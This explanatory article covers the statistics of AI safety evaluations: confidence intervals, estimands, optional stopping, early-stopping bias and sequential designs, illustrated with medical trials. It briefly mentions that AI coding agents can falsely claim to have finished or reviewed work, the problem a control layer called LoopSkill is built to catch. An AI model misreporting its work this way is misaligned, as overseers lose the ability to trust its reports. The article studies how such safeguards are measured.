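# Statistical validity of reported effects in evaluations of AI safety interventions

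## What it means to measure the effect of a safety intervention

A safety intervention is a change meant to make an AI system less harmful. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, remove hazardous material from its training text, screen its inputs or outputs with a classifier (a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless), or change the product around it, for instance by pointing distressed users to a crisis line. People who make such changes want to know how much harm they prevent, and they usually report the percentage by which the rate of bad outputs fell. Researchers in medicine have long had to judge how far to believe numbers like this, and most of the vocabulary for doing so comes from their field.

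In an invented example, a model complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts before safety training and with 60 of the same 1,000 afterwards. The groups being compared, here the model before and after training, are called the arms of the study. The compliance rate falls from 10 percent to 6 percent, a difference of 4 percentage points and a relative reduction of 40 percent. Both figures are correct, but the relative reduction sounds more impressive.

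### Where effect claims come from

The design that takes the fewest resources has two models answer the same prompts. OpenAI used it when it updated ChatGPT's default model in the autumn of 2025. It compared the August 15 and October 3 versions on the same safety evaluations and had other language models grade the answers. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful.

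Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, yields a similar comparison if testers attack the system both with and without a defence. The usual result is a pair of attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading, because the rate is the share of harmful goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. A tester who tries fifty times to get instructions for a phishing site and succeeds once may record a full success for that goal.

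Measuring the effect of data filtering requires a separate training run for each arm, and not every study has an unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared language models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, first on questions that stand in for knowledge of biological threats and then under attack. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on Evo 2, a model of genomes, in which further training on the viral genomes left out of the original data restored some dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the newer study trained protein models of several sizes at several levels of filtering. Even when a study has both arms, a thousand prompts can measure the difference between two particular models fairly precisely and still leave uncertain how much of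 that difference another pair of runs would reproduce.

Some harms depend on what people do with an AI system, and researchers study these harms with randomised trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the design, in which researchers randomly assign access to the AI and measure participants' behaviour, performance or wellbeing. Randomisation matters because people who choose to use a system differ from those who don't. In an example from Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, schools that choose to adopt a reading app may also have keener teachers, so a comparison with other schools would mistake the teachers' effect for the app's. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance at the start. Randomisation does not prevent later problems, such as participants dropping out, members of the control group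 secretly using the AI, or the developer updating the model during the trial.

Before-and-after figures from deployment come closest to measuring the harm people care about, but they have the weakest controls. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the October update cut responses falling short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent across several mental health domains. The users, their topics and the tools that detect such conversations can all change between two dates. OpenAI also estimates that only about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and with events this rare, small changes in detection can affect the result a lot. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

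### Random error, bias and the interval

If the team in the example drew another 1,000 prompts of the same kind, the counts might come out as 94 and 66. This is random error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The standard error expresses its typical size. For two separate samples it is the square root of the summed variances:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

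A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the result, here from 1.6 to 6.4 points. A standard calculation from the ratio of the two rates gives an interval of about 18 to 56 percent for the relative reduction. The 95 percent describes the method, which, as Patra and Jha put it, produces intervals that capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies run to a fixed plan. The p-value, about 0.001 in the example, is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the intervention had no effect and all the other assumptions held. It is not the probability that the training did nothing, though people often read it that way.

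The formula also assumes that the 1,000 prompts are independent draws from the kind of prompt the claim is about, that the judge scores one answer to each without error, and that the team fixed the number of prompts in advance. It treats the arms as two unrelated samples, although both models answered the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares this to two students, whose ten-point gap in scores means more if they sat the same exam than if they sat different ones. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) presents both the unpaired method and a paired one, which uses the difference on each prompt. Suppose the model complied with 50 prompts both before and after training, 50 only before, and 10 only after. The totals are still 100 and 60, but the standard error drops to about 0.76 points and the interval narrows to between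 2.5 and 5.5.

Correlation among the prompts, by contrast, makes the formula understate the standard error. A thousand prompts made by paraphrasing a hundred requests ten ways contain much less information than the thousand independent prompts the formula assumes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. If the example's standard error of 1.2 points were too small by that much, the true value would be between 2 and 3 points. With a standard error of 2 points, the interval would only just exclude zero, and with 3 points it would run from a worsening of about 2 points to an improvement of about 10.

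Many evaluations report no confidence interval. According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), the dominant practice is to publish one accuracy figure per model and call the model with the higher figure better. Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine models on a general-knowledge test and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Reporting an interval would often temper a claim without overturning it. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that an update to the free ChatGPT model in October 2026 lowered its score on OpenAI's mental health benchmark from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's error was similar and the two scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly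 0.4 to 5.7 points. The decline is therefore probably real, but it could be tiny or fairly serious.

Bias is a systematic gap between the result and the truth, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and a judge scores 80 percent of each system's outputs correctly. The judge's mistakes are more often "harmful" for one system and "harmless" for the other, so the measured rates average 60 and 46 percent. Testing a million prompts would produce a very narrow interval around a difference of 14 points, although the true difference is zero.

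Ordinary choices of question format can move results by as much as the 4-point effect in the example. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave models otherwise identical questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, each with its own scoring method, and found that measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 points.

### What the 4 points are an estimate of

An interval describes uncertainty about some quantity, and somebody has to say which. In statistics that quantity is the estimand, and the number a study obtains for it is the estimate. The most developed scheme for writing an estimand down is a guideline for drug trials known as ICH E9(R1), from the international council that harmonises medicines regulation. The American regulator issued it as FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It builds an estimand out of five attributes, which carry over to the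 example like this:

| Attribute | What it fixes | One possible choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The cases the claim covers | English requests that the developer's policy forbids |
| Treatment | The conditions under comparison, in full | The model with safety training against the same model without it, with identical instructions, filters and settings |
| Outcome variable | What testers record for each case | Whether the judge scores a single answer as compliance |
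| Interrupting events | How to count a case when something alters or cuts off the outcome | An answer that a filter cuts off counts as no compliance |
| Summary measure | How the single outcomes become one figure | Difference between the two compliance rates |

The treatment is easy to describe too narrowly. For internet-delivered therapy programs, *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (2025) warns against equating the treatment with the software, since the regimen also includes things like permitted medication and emergency procedures. For a chatbot, the equivalents are the hidden instructions, the filters and the sampling settings. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, goes further and argues that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the way testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker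 and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

Interrupting events, which the guideline calls intercurrent events, need the most explanation. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of two ways to give fluid during emergency bowel surgery, in which some patients have their operation cancelled after randomisation. Including these patients gives the effect across everyone assigned to a method, which is closer to zero because the method cannot help people who never have surgery. Restricting the analysis to patients who would have surgery whichever method they were assigned gives the effect in that group, which is arguably more useful to know.

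An output filter that stops an answer halfway raises the same sort of choice. Testers can score the fragment that reached the user, count the interruption itself as a safe outcome, or try to estimate what the model would have written without the filter. Someone who runs a chat service may want one of the first two, while someone worried that the model will be stolen and run without its filters wants the last. If a test server crashes, the testers lose an outcome they meant to collect. The FDA guidance treats this as missing data, which is a problem to handle in the analysis rather than part of defining what to measure.

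The summary measure can also obscure the size of an effect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) stated that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but gave no starting rate, sample size or uncertainty interval. If this is a relative gain, the share of safe responses could have risen from 40 to 60 percent, which cuts unsafe responses by a third, or from 60 to 90 percent, which cuts them by three quarters.

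OpenAI's reported results for the October 2025 update show how much reasonable estimands can differ. On psychosis, mania and related conditions, OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in live traffic fell 65 percent relative to the August version. Clinicians who rated responses to hard cases found 39 percent fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o, an older model. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compliance with OpenAI's standards rose from 27 to 92 percent, so failures fell 89 percent, from 73 to 8 percent. These figures could all be correct, but they aren't interchangeable because the population, comparator and judge vary among them.

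Medicine itself was late to start stating estimands. *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* (2021) examined 50 trial protocols and found that none explicitly described its estimand, and that in 74 percent the reviewers could not infer it.

### Other ways to arrive at 60

Suppose the team had 2,000 prompts ready but stopped at 1,000 because the gap looked convincing. In the second thousand, the untrained model might have complied 100 times again and the trained one 90 times. Over all 2,000 prompts, the counts would be 200 and 150, a reduction of 25 percent instead of 40. Stopping early because of the results tends to bias the estimated effect, upward if the results looked good and downward if they looked disappointing.

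Or suppose 50 of the trained model's answers timed out and the scoring script counted the blanks as refusals. If the model would have complied in all 50 cases, the correct count would be 110, and the training would have made things slightly worse. A script can also make an intervention look less effective than it is. If it discards 400 one-line refusals from the trained model as malformed, and the old model never writes such refusals, the trained model's rate becomes 60 out of 600, which is 10 percent again, and the measured benefit disappears.

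A difference in the number of tries per prompt can produce the entire measured effect. If training changed nothing, both models might comply with 60 of the 1,000 prompts on a single try. If the untrained model instead gets two tries per prompt, and a prompt counts as a failure when the model complies on either try, its total will be between 60, if the same prompts always get through, and about 116, if every prompt has an equal and independent 6 percent chance each time. The untrained model could therefore fail on 100 prompts and the trained model on 60, even though training had no effect. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The intervention looks more effective than it is when the untrained model gets extra tries, and less effective when the trained model does.

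Optional stopping is the fault of looking at the results so far before deciding whether to collect more data. Unequal loss occurs when people leave a study, or outputs go unscored, at different rates or for different reasons in the two arms. Unequal timing or exposure occurs when timing starts at a different point in each arm, or when one arm gets more attempts, conversation turns, days or training than the other.

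## Stopping a study when the result looks good

Optional stopping makes an ineffective intervention more likely to appear effective, and it tends to exaggerate the effect of one that works a little. The exaggeration probably matters more to anyone who wants to know how much harm a safeguard prevents, and stricter significance thresholds don't remove it.

### Extra looks and false positives

Suppose safety training has no effect, and a team tests for a difference at the usual 5 percent level after 1,000 prompts. If 1,000 teams did this, about 50 would find a significant difference by luck. If the other 950 teams continued to 2,000 prompts and tested again, about 30 more would find one, because luck in the second thousand would make some borderline results significant. The overall error rate is then about 8 percent, even though each test used the 5 percent level.

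Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic calculations of this effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulates the rates for equally spaced looks at a normally distributed outcome:

| Number of looks at the 5 percent level | Chance of at least one significant result when there is no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
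| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten independent tests would give a false positive rate of 40 percent. The actual rate is lower because the looks share data. Nine tenths of the data at the tenth look was already there at the ninth. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. The running total of chance differences drifts about as fast as its standard error grows, so it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that error.

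These tests are two-sided, so about half of the false positives make the intervention look harmful. A team that stops only when the intervention looks beneficial would wrongly report a benefit about 4 percent of the time with two looks at the data and nearly 10 percent with ten, compared with 2.5 percent for a single test.

The false positive rate rises somewhat more slowly for yes-or-no outcomes like compliance. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces figures from Armitage and colleagues for an experimenter who tests after every new pair of observations. After 100 pairs, the false positive rate is 37 percent for a continuous measurement and 23 percent for a binary one. False positives are less common with binary data because the first few pairs can't reach significance. Even if five pairs all favour the same arm, the two-sided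 p-value is 0.0625.

Ludbrook writes about laboratory science, which is closer to AI evaluation than drug trials are in that experiments are quick and nobody outside the laboratory knows when the researchers first analysed the data. Ludbrook describes researchers who guess at a sample size, find that the result is not quite significant, then run a few more experiments and test again until they either reach P = 0.05 or give up. They are surprised when Ludbrook tells them that this is bad statistics.

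Ludbrook is more lenient towards researchers who planned their sample size properly, narrowly missed significance and then recalculated how much data they needed. Ludbrook presents an argument that their final test needs no adjustment, but this isn't quite right, because extending the study still raises the false positive rate. If a team doubles its sample only when the first p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.10, the rate rises from 5 to about 5.8 percent. The increase is small, but it grows if the team is willing to extend again, or to extend after higher p-values.

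Medical researchers used to do much the same thing openly. Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials in the 1970s and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was running, typically every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock also shows how much interim results can vary. In a lymphoma trial, the gap in response rates between two drug combinations was 24 percentage points after 25 patients, 2 after 76, and 18 after 126. The last difference would be significant at the 5 percent level in an ordinary test, but it didn't meet the stricter threshold that Pocock calculates for a trial analysed five times.

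Medicine was slow to act on this problem. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how McPherson explained it to doctors in 1974 in two pages, with one table of inflated error rates and another of corrected thresholds. American and European regulators did not endorse planned corrections until 1998, and Gluud and Thorlund say that many trials still handle interim analyses loosely.

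Internet companies can check the results of an online experiment every day or even every minute, which makes stopping early more tempting. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance*, call early stopping in online experiments a potential "temporal form of data dredging". If a company tests a chatbot safeguard on live users for two weeks and checks once a day at the 5 percent level, its false positive rate is between 19 percent (the rate for ten checks) and 25 percent (the rate for twenty). Tracking several kinds of harm and stopping when any of them improves would raise the rate further.

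### How far the estimate overshoots

Even if the intervention works, a team that stops when the result crosses a threshold tends to overestimate the effect, because estimates inflated by chance are more likely to cross it. This exaggeration is easy to calculate for a single look at the data. Let θ be the true effect and s the standard error, and suppose the estimate X is normally distributed around θ. The team announces a result only if X is above c = 1.96s, the usual threshold for significance.

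Write X as θ + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The condition X > c then becomes Z > a, with a = (c − θ)/s. To get the average of Z above a, integrate zφ(z) from a to infinity and divide by the probability of landing there, which is 1 − Φ(a). Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. Because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), the integral is simply φ(a), and so

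E[X | X > c] = θ + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)).

If the true effect is 1s, then a is 0.96, φ(a) is about 0.252 and 1 − Φ(a) is about 0.169. The second term is therefore about 1.49s, and the average announced effect is 2.5s, two and a half times the truth. Other true effects give the following results:

| True effect | Chance of crossing the line | Average estimate among those that cross | Exaggeration |
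|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 7% | 2.4s | 4.8 times |
| 1s | 17% | 2.5s | 2.5 times |
| 2s | 52% | 2.8s | 1.4 times |
| 3s | 85% | 3.3s | 1.1 times |
| 4s | 98% | 4.05s | 1.01 times |

The average announced effect barely changes between the first two rows, although the true effect doubles. When a study is too small to detect the true effect reliably, the announced effect depends mostly on the threshold.

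This formula applies whenever results are filtered by significance, even if a team always runs exactly 1,000 prompts and publishes only when the result is significant. Interim looks increase the exaggeration because they apply the filter while s is still large. Suppose safety training lowers a model's compliance rate from 10 to 8.8 percent, a true effect of 1.2 points, and the standard error at 1,000 prompts is also 1.2 points. Teams that test only at 1,000 prompts and get a significant result will report an average reduction of 3.0 points. That average would be 2.2 points if they tested only at 2,000 prompts, and 5.8 if they tested only at 250. A reader who saw only the significant results might conclude that the interventions tested on the fewest prompts worked best.

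Some statisticians think the stopping rule should not affect how data are interpreted. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued against interpreting data through error rates and in favour of the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable those data are under each possible effect. Under this principle, if two teams both observe 100 and 60 failures in 1,000 prompts, they have the same evidence, even if one team would have continued after a weaker result. This is because their data are equally probable under any given effect, up to a constant factor.

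The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the raw estimate. A Bayesian who follows the principle also needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different effects were beforehand. If the effects of comparable interventions centre on zero with a standard deviation of s, the best guess after a single look is half the observed effect, so an observed 2.5s becomes 1.25s. If interventions really follow that distribution, the halved estimates are correct on average, whatever made the team stop. But nobody knows the distribution very well for a new kind of safeguard, and a developer's prior may be optimistic.

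### What happened in medical trials

The best-known evidence on how much early stopping matters in practice is the STOPIT-2 review, *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010). It compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and had not. Effects were measured as relative risks, the rate of bad outcomes in the treated arm divided by the rate in the control arm. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95 percent interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials of a drug showed a relative risk of 0.80, a 20 percent reduction, the stopped trials would typically show about 0.57, a 43 percent reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

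The gap depended heavily on how many outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, a trial had recorded when it stopped. The ratio was 0.37 with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 with between 200 and 500, and 0.88 with more than 500. The calculation above predicts this pattern. When events are rare and the arms are of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is roughly 2/√E, where E is the total number of events. In a trial with 50 events, the observed reduction must therefore be about 43 percent to reach significance on an ordinary test, so a modest observed benefit cannot be significant. With 500 events, a reduction of about 16 percent is enough.

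For AI evaluations, this means the number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts. The earlier safety training example had 100 failures before training and 60 after, which is only 160 events in 2,000 answers. Bassler and colleagues found the largest gaps below 200 events. Their ratios come from medical treatments, though, so they aren't suitable as correction factors for AI results.

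Having a formal stopping rule didn't seem to help much. Of the 91 stopped trials, 69 had planned one, but once Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having a rule made no significant difference to how much the effect was exaggerated. A good rule limits how often a trial of a useless drug stops early for benefit, but the trials that do stop early are still disproportionately those in which chance made the drug look better than it is.

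An exaggerated result can also keep influencing decisions after later evidence casts doubt on it. Catalog of Bias' *Early Stopping Bias* describes a 2001 trial of activated protein C for severe sepsis that stopped early when interim results suggested the drug reduced deaths. A later trial failed to confirm the benefit and raised concerns about bleeding, but guidelines kept recommending the drug for several years before it was withdrawn from the market.

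### The case against STOPIT-2

Several prominent statisticians thought the review had made an elementary mistake. In letters published together as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor compared it to an experiment in which researchers wait to see which patients recover, put them in the treatment group and then announce that the treatment works. These trials stop early because their results are good, so as a group they are bound to look better than completed trials. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, so it makes no sense to call a subset of results biased when they were selected by size. They argued that the average of all the trials is close to correct and that leaving out the stopped ones would bias it.

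Comparing studies that stopped early with studies that continued can overstate how much early stopping inflates estimates. Suppose many teams study an intervention whose true effect is 1s, where s is the standard error at 1,000 prompts. Each team checks its estimate once, at 1,000 prompts, stops if it exceeds 1.96s, and otherwise continues to 2,000 prompts. About 17 percent of the teams stop, with an average estimate of 2.5s. The other teams' final estimates average 0.85s, which is below the true effect because the teams with the highest early estimates have been removed from this group. The stopped studies' average is therefore 2.9 times the continued studies' average, but only 2.5 times the true effect.

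If someone then pools all the studies and gives each prompt equal weight, the average over many studies is exactly 1s, because a decision to stop affects how many prompts follow but not the expected result on any of them. Studies with lucky early results stop sooner, so they contribute fewer prompts and count for less in the average. Giving each study equal weight regardless of size would leave a bias of about 13 percent, and discarding the stopped studies would leave a bias of 15 percent in the other direction.

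The critics are therefore right that comparing stopped with completed trials overstates the problem, at least where the completed trials could have stopped early too. It is unclear how many could have. Only 55 of the 424 completed trials reported a planned stopping rule, which suggests that most could not. But in their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori concede that readers usually can't tell from a trial's published methods whether it could have stopped early.

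Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with all trials pooled, including the stopped ones, which gave a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.71. At that ratio, a drug with a pooled relative risk of 0.80 would show about 0.68 in a typical stopped trial, a 32 percent reduction in risk when the best estimate is 20 percent. Guyatt and colleagues think even this understates the exaggeration, because the pooled estimate may itself be too optimistic. Disappointing trials often stay unpublished, and an early success can have a "freezing effect" on later research.

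Another objection is that stopping early makes little difference to the estimate when the true effect is large. According to Bassler and colleagues, a simulation by Freidlin and Korn found this, and it agrees with the bottom rows of the table above. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney gave the example of a trial of radiotherapy for oesophageal cancer that stopped recruiting after only 90 evaluable patients. Three years later, 30 percent of the patients given radiotherapy with chemotherapy were alive, compared with none of those given the comparison treatment. They also found that the review had poorly matched trials of a drug given after breast cancer surgery with a group made up mostly of trials in metastatic cancer. Guyatt and colleagues answered that cancer trials as a group had a ratio of 0.75, close to the overall figure.

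I find less disagreement here than the tone of the letters implies.

 

Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accept that a trial stopped for benefit tends to overestimate the effect, but they want researchers to adjust the estimate with existing methods instead of avoiding early stopping. A reader with a full set of studies can include the stopped one at its proper weight, but a reader who has only that study should expect the true effect to be smaller than the estimate, unless the estimate was many standard errors from zero. Readers of AI safety claims often have only one study, since a developer may test a safeguard on one version of a model and replace that version before anyone repeats the test.

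### Stopping because the news is bad

Researchers also stop studies for futility, when the intervention seems unlikely to show a benefit if they continue. This biases the estimates from the stopped studies downward. With a true effect of 1s, about 16 percent of teams will see an estimate below zero at their first look. If they all stop there, their estimates will average −0.5s, and they will report a mildly useful intervention as mildly harmful. The teams that continue are those with higher first estimates, so if they double their sample, their final estimates will average 1.14s, which is slightly too high.

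Catalog of Bias gives the example of GUIDE-IT, a trial that used a blood marker to guide treatment for heart failure and stopped when success looked unlikely. A later analysis that combined it with other trials found a benefit, but the benefit wasn't apparent when the analysts kept only the studies at low risk of bias, so GUIDE-IT's result may have been correct.

Stopping a trial because of apparent harm tends to exaggerate the harm. If a safeguard has no effect on how often a model refuses innocent requests, and a team abandons it only when the measured increase in refusals exceeds 1.96s, the abandoned trials will show an average increase of 2.3s. This could give useful safeguards a bad reputation. Stopping can still be the right decision, because the people in a trial matter more than the precision of its result.

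The Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy after menopause, stopped in 2002 when an interim review found more breast cancer and no benefit for the heart. Catalog of Bias cites the trial as an example of early stopping for harm, but the later corrections it describes mostly concerned which women took part and which hormones they received. Running the trial longer with the same women and drugs would not have resolved those problems.

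Checks for harm can also fail to stop a study that should stop. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated an experiment with 2,000 participants and one interim look, where the treatment harmed a minority and had no effect on everyone else. When the harmed group made up 10 percent of participants, a standard test on the combined data stopped the experiment less than 20 percent of the time, even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation of the outcome, because averaging over all participants shrank the effect to a tenth of its size. A chatbot change that harms a small group of vulnerable users could pass the same kind of check.

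Stopping a study for reasons unrelated to its results, such as a lost grant, makes its estimates less precise but does not bias them. It is hard to establish that the reasons were unrelated when the people who decided to stop had already seen the data.

### LoopSkill

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, report this situation in their own work. LoopSkill is a control layer for AI coding agents, which edit software and run tests with little supervision. It rejects an agent's claim to have finished or reviewed work unless the records match the exact version of the code. The experiment measured how much less work agents complete with this safeguard, but did not estimate how many false claims it lets through.

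The LoopSkill study was originally planned with 140 runs. An agent with LoopSkill and an agent with an independent reviewer would each attempt 60 software repairs, and an ordinary agent would attempt 20 of the same repairs. After interim results were visible, the author cut the study to those 20 tasks for all three agents, or 60 runs in total, citing time, resources and concerns about whether the experiment suited its purpose. The agent with LoopSkill solved 7 of 19 scored tasks, the agent with a reviewer solved 11 of 19, and the ordinary agent solved 14 of 20.

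The direction of any bias depends on the reason for the cut. If poor interim results for LoopSkill contributed to it, the study resembles one stopped for futility and probably makes LoopSkill look worse than it is. If time and money were the only reasons, the cut just made the results less precise. It is unclear from the paper which happened, and its authors may not know for certain.

Their disclosure is still very valuable, because twenty tasks in three arms would look like a complete design to readers who didn't know about the other 80 runs. They had also picked the 20 tasks before the experiment, without reference to outcomes, so they couldn't choose favorable tasks when they cut the study down. And they label all their intervals and p-values as descriptive, not confirmatory.

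Zhao and colleagues also report 14 runs that had already finished on tasks outside the chosen 20. LoopSkill succeeded in 3 of 8 of these and the agent with a reviewer in 2 of 6. Adding them to the main results would give 10 of 27 against 13 of 25 and narrow the gap from 21 percentage points to 15. They don't pool the two sets, which seems sensible because the extra runs are few and don't form matched pairs. Still, the narrower gap is weak evidence that the main result overstates LoopSkill's disadvantage.

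Disclosing that a study stopped early doesn't make up for the data it didn't collect. On 4 of the 18 tasks with a valid score in both arms, the agent with a reviewer succeeded and LoopSkill failed, and the reverse never happened. Even when all four differences favor the same arm, as they do here, an exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125. At the same rate, the arms would have differed on about 13 of the planned 60 tasks, enough for a fairly clear answer.

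The cut did much less damage to the comparison between LoopSkill and the ordinary agent, which lost no data because the plan never included more than 20 tasks for it. The ordinary agent succeeded on 6 tasks where LoopSkill did not, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.03). The paper treats this comparison as secondary. The comparison is also weaker because the runs followed a fixed order and the agents' memory stayed on, so experience from one run could have carried over to another.

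## Rules that allow a study to stop early

Zhao and colleagues had no stopping rule when they stopped the LoopSkill study early, so nobody can calculate how often stopping that way would give a misleading result. If a team writes down its rule before it sees any results, a statistician can work out the false positive rate of the whole procedure and choose thresholds that keep it at 5 percent. Many medical trials do this with group sequential designs, which allow a planned number of looks at the results. Anytime-valid tests allow a look after every prompt. Precision-based rules end the study once the estimate is precise enough, whether the result is good or bad.

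### A planned number of looks

In a group sequential design, the team collects data in batches and tests all the data so far after each one. It stops if the p-value falls below the threshold for that look. The ordinary 5 percent threshold would give a false positive rate of about 14 percent over five looks, so the thresholds must be lower. Dividing 5 percent by five would be stricter than necessary, because the looks share data. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives these thresholds for five equally spaced looks:

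| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

With five equally spaced looks at the data, Pocock's rule requires an effect of about 2.41 standard errors to stop at any look. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold is 2.04 divided by the square root of the fraction of data collected, so it falls from 4.56 standard errors at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Both rules keep the overall false positive rate at 5 percent, and the Haybittle-Peto rule keeps it at approximately 5 percent.

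Suppose the team in the safety training example plans 5,000 prompts and tests the results after every 1,000. At the first look, it has 100 failures before training and 60 after, with a p-value of about 0.001. The team would stop under Pocock's rule and report a 40 percent reduction, but it would continue under the O'Brien-Fleming rule. If the next 1,000 prompts bring the totals to 200 and 150, as in the earlier example, the estimated reduction falls to 25 percent and the p-value is about 0.005. This is still above the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 0.0013 for the second look, so the team would continue under that rule.

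Another drawback of Pocock's rule is that a team that reaches the last look with a p-value of 0.03 has to call the result non-significant, although it would have been significant in a study with no interim looks. Many clinicians find this hard to accept. But the rule saves more data when the intervention works. The same chapter compares designs with three looks and a 90 percent chance of detecting the planned effect. If the effect is as large as planned, a trial under Pocock's rule uses on average 72 percent of the data needed without interim looks, compared with 80 percent under the O'Brien-Fleming rule. If the trial never stops early, Pocock's rule requires 15 percent more data than a trial without interim looks, while O'Brien-Fleming requires only 2 percent more.

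A team can set different thresholds for stopping a study because of benefit and because of harm. A protocol for testing chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, plans interim analyses at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the data. The threshold for harm is about 2.4 standard errors at each analysis, while the one for benefit starts at 4.33 and falls to 2.96 and then 2.36. The threshold for harm is lower at the first two analyses because the trial's purpose isn't to prove harm conclusively. A lower early threshold for harm also seems sensible when testing a chatbot safeguard that might make some conversations worse.

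These tables assume equally spaced looks, which are hard to arrange in practice. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, removes this requirement. The team chooses a function that fixes how much of the 5 percent it may have used by the time it has collected a fraction t of the planned data. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* describes two common choices, which in their standard form are:

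Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Halfway through, the Pocock type has spent about 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the O'Brien-Fleming type about 0.6. At each look, the statistician sets the threshold so that the chance of having wrongly stopped by then equals the amount spent. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives the example of a look planned for 50 percent of the data that happens at 53 percent for practical reasons. The statistician then uses the function's value at 53 percent. If a team moves a look because the results are promising, the chance of wrongly stopping can still exceed 5 percent.

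Ciolino and colleagues also describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from the brain after a stroke. The trial was planned for 690 patients but stopped after its first interim analysis, of 174 patients, when the odds ratio in favour of the procedure was 2.24. By then the investigators had enrolled 221 patients, and the odds ratio for all of them was 2.28. Ciolino and colleagues call the change trivial, but such a small change is only weak evidence that the first estimate was right, because nearly four fifths of the patients in the second analysis were also in the first.

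Futility rules instead stop a study when its p-value is too high. In a trial of intensive glucose control after stroke, the futility threshold was 0.949 after about 500 patients and 0.293 after about 1,100, when the trial stopped. An interim look that can only end a study for futility doesn't raise the false positive rate, but it makes the team more likely to miss a real effect.

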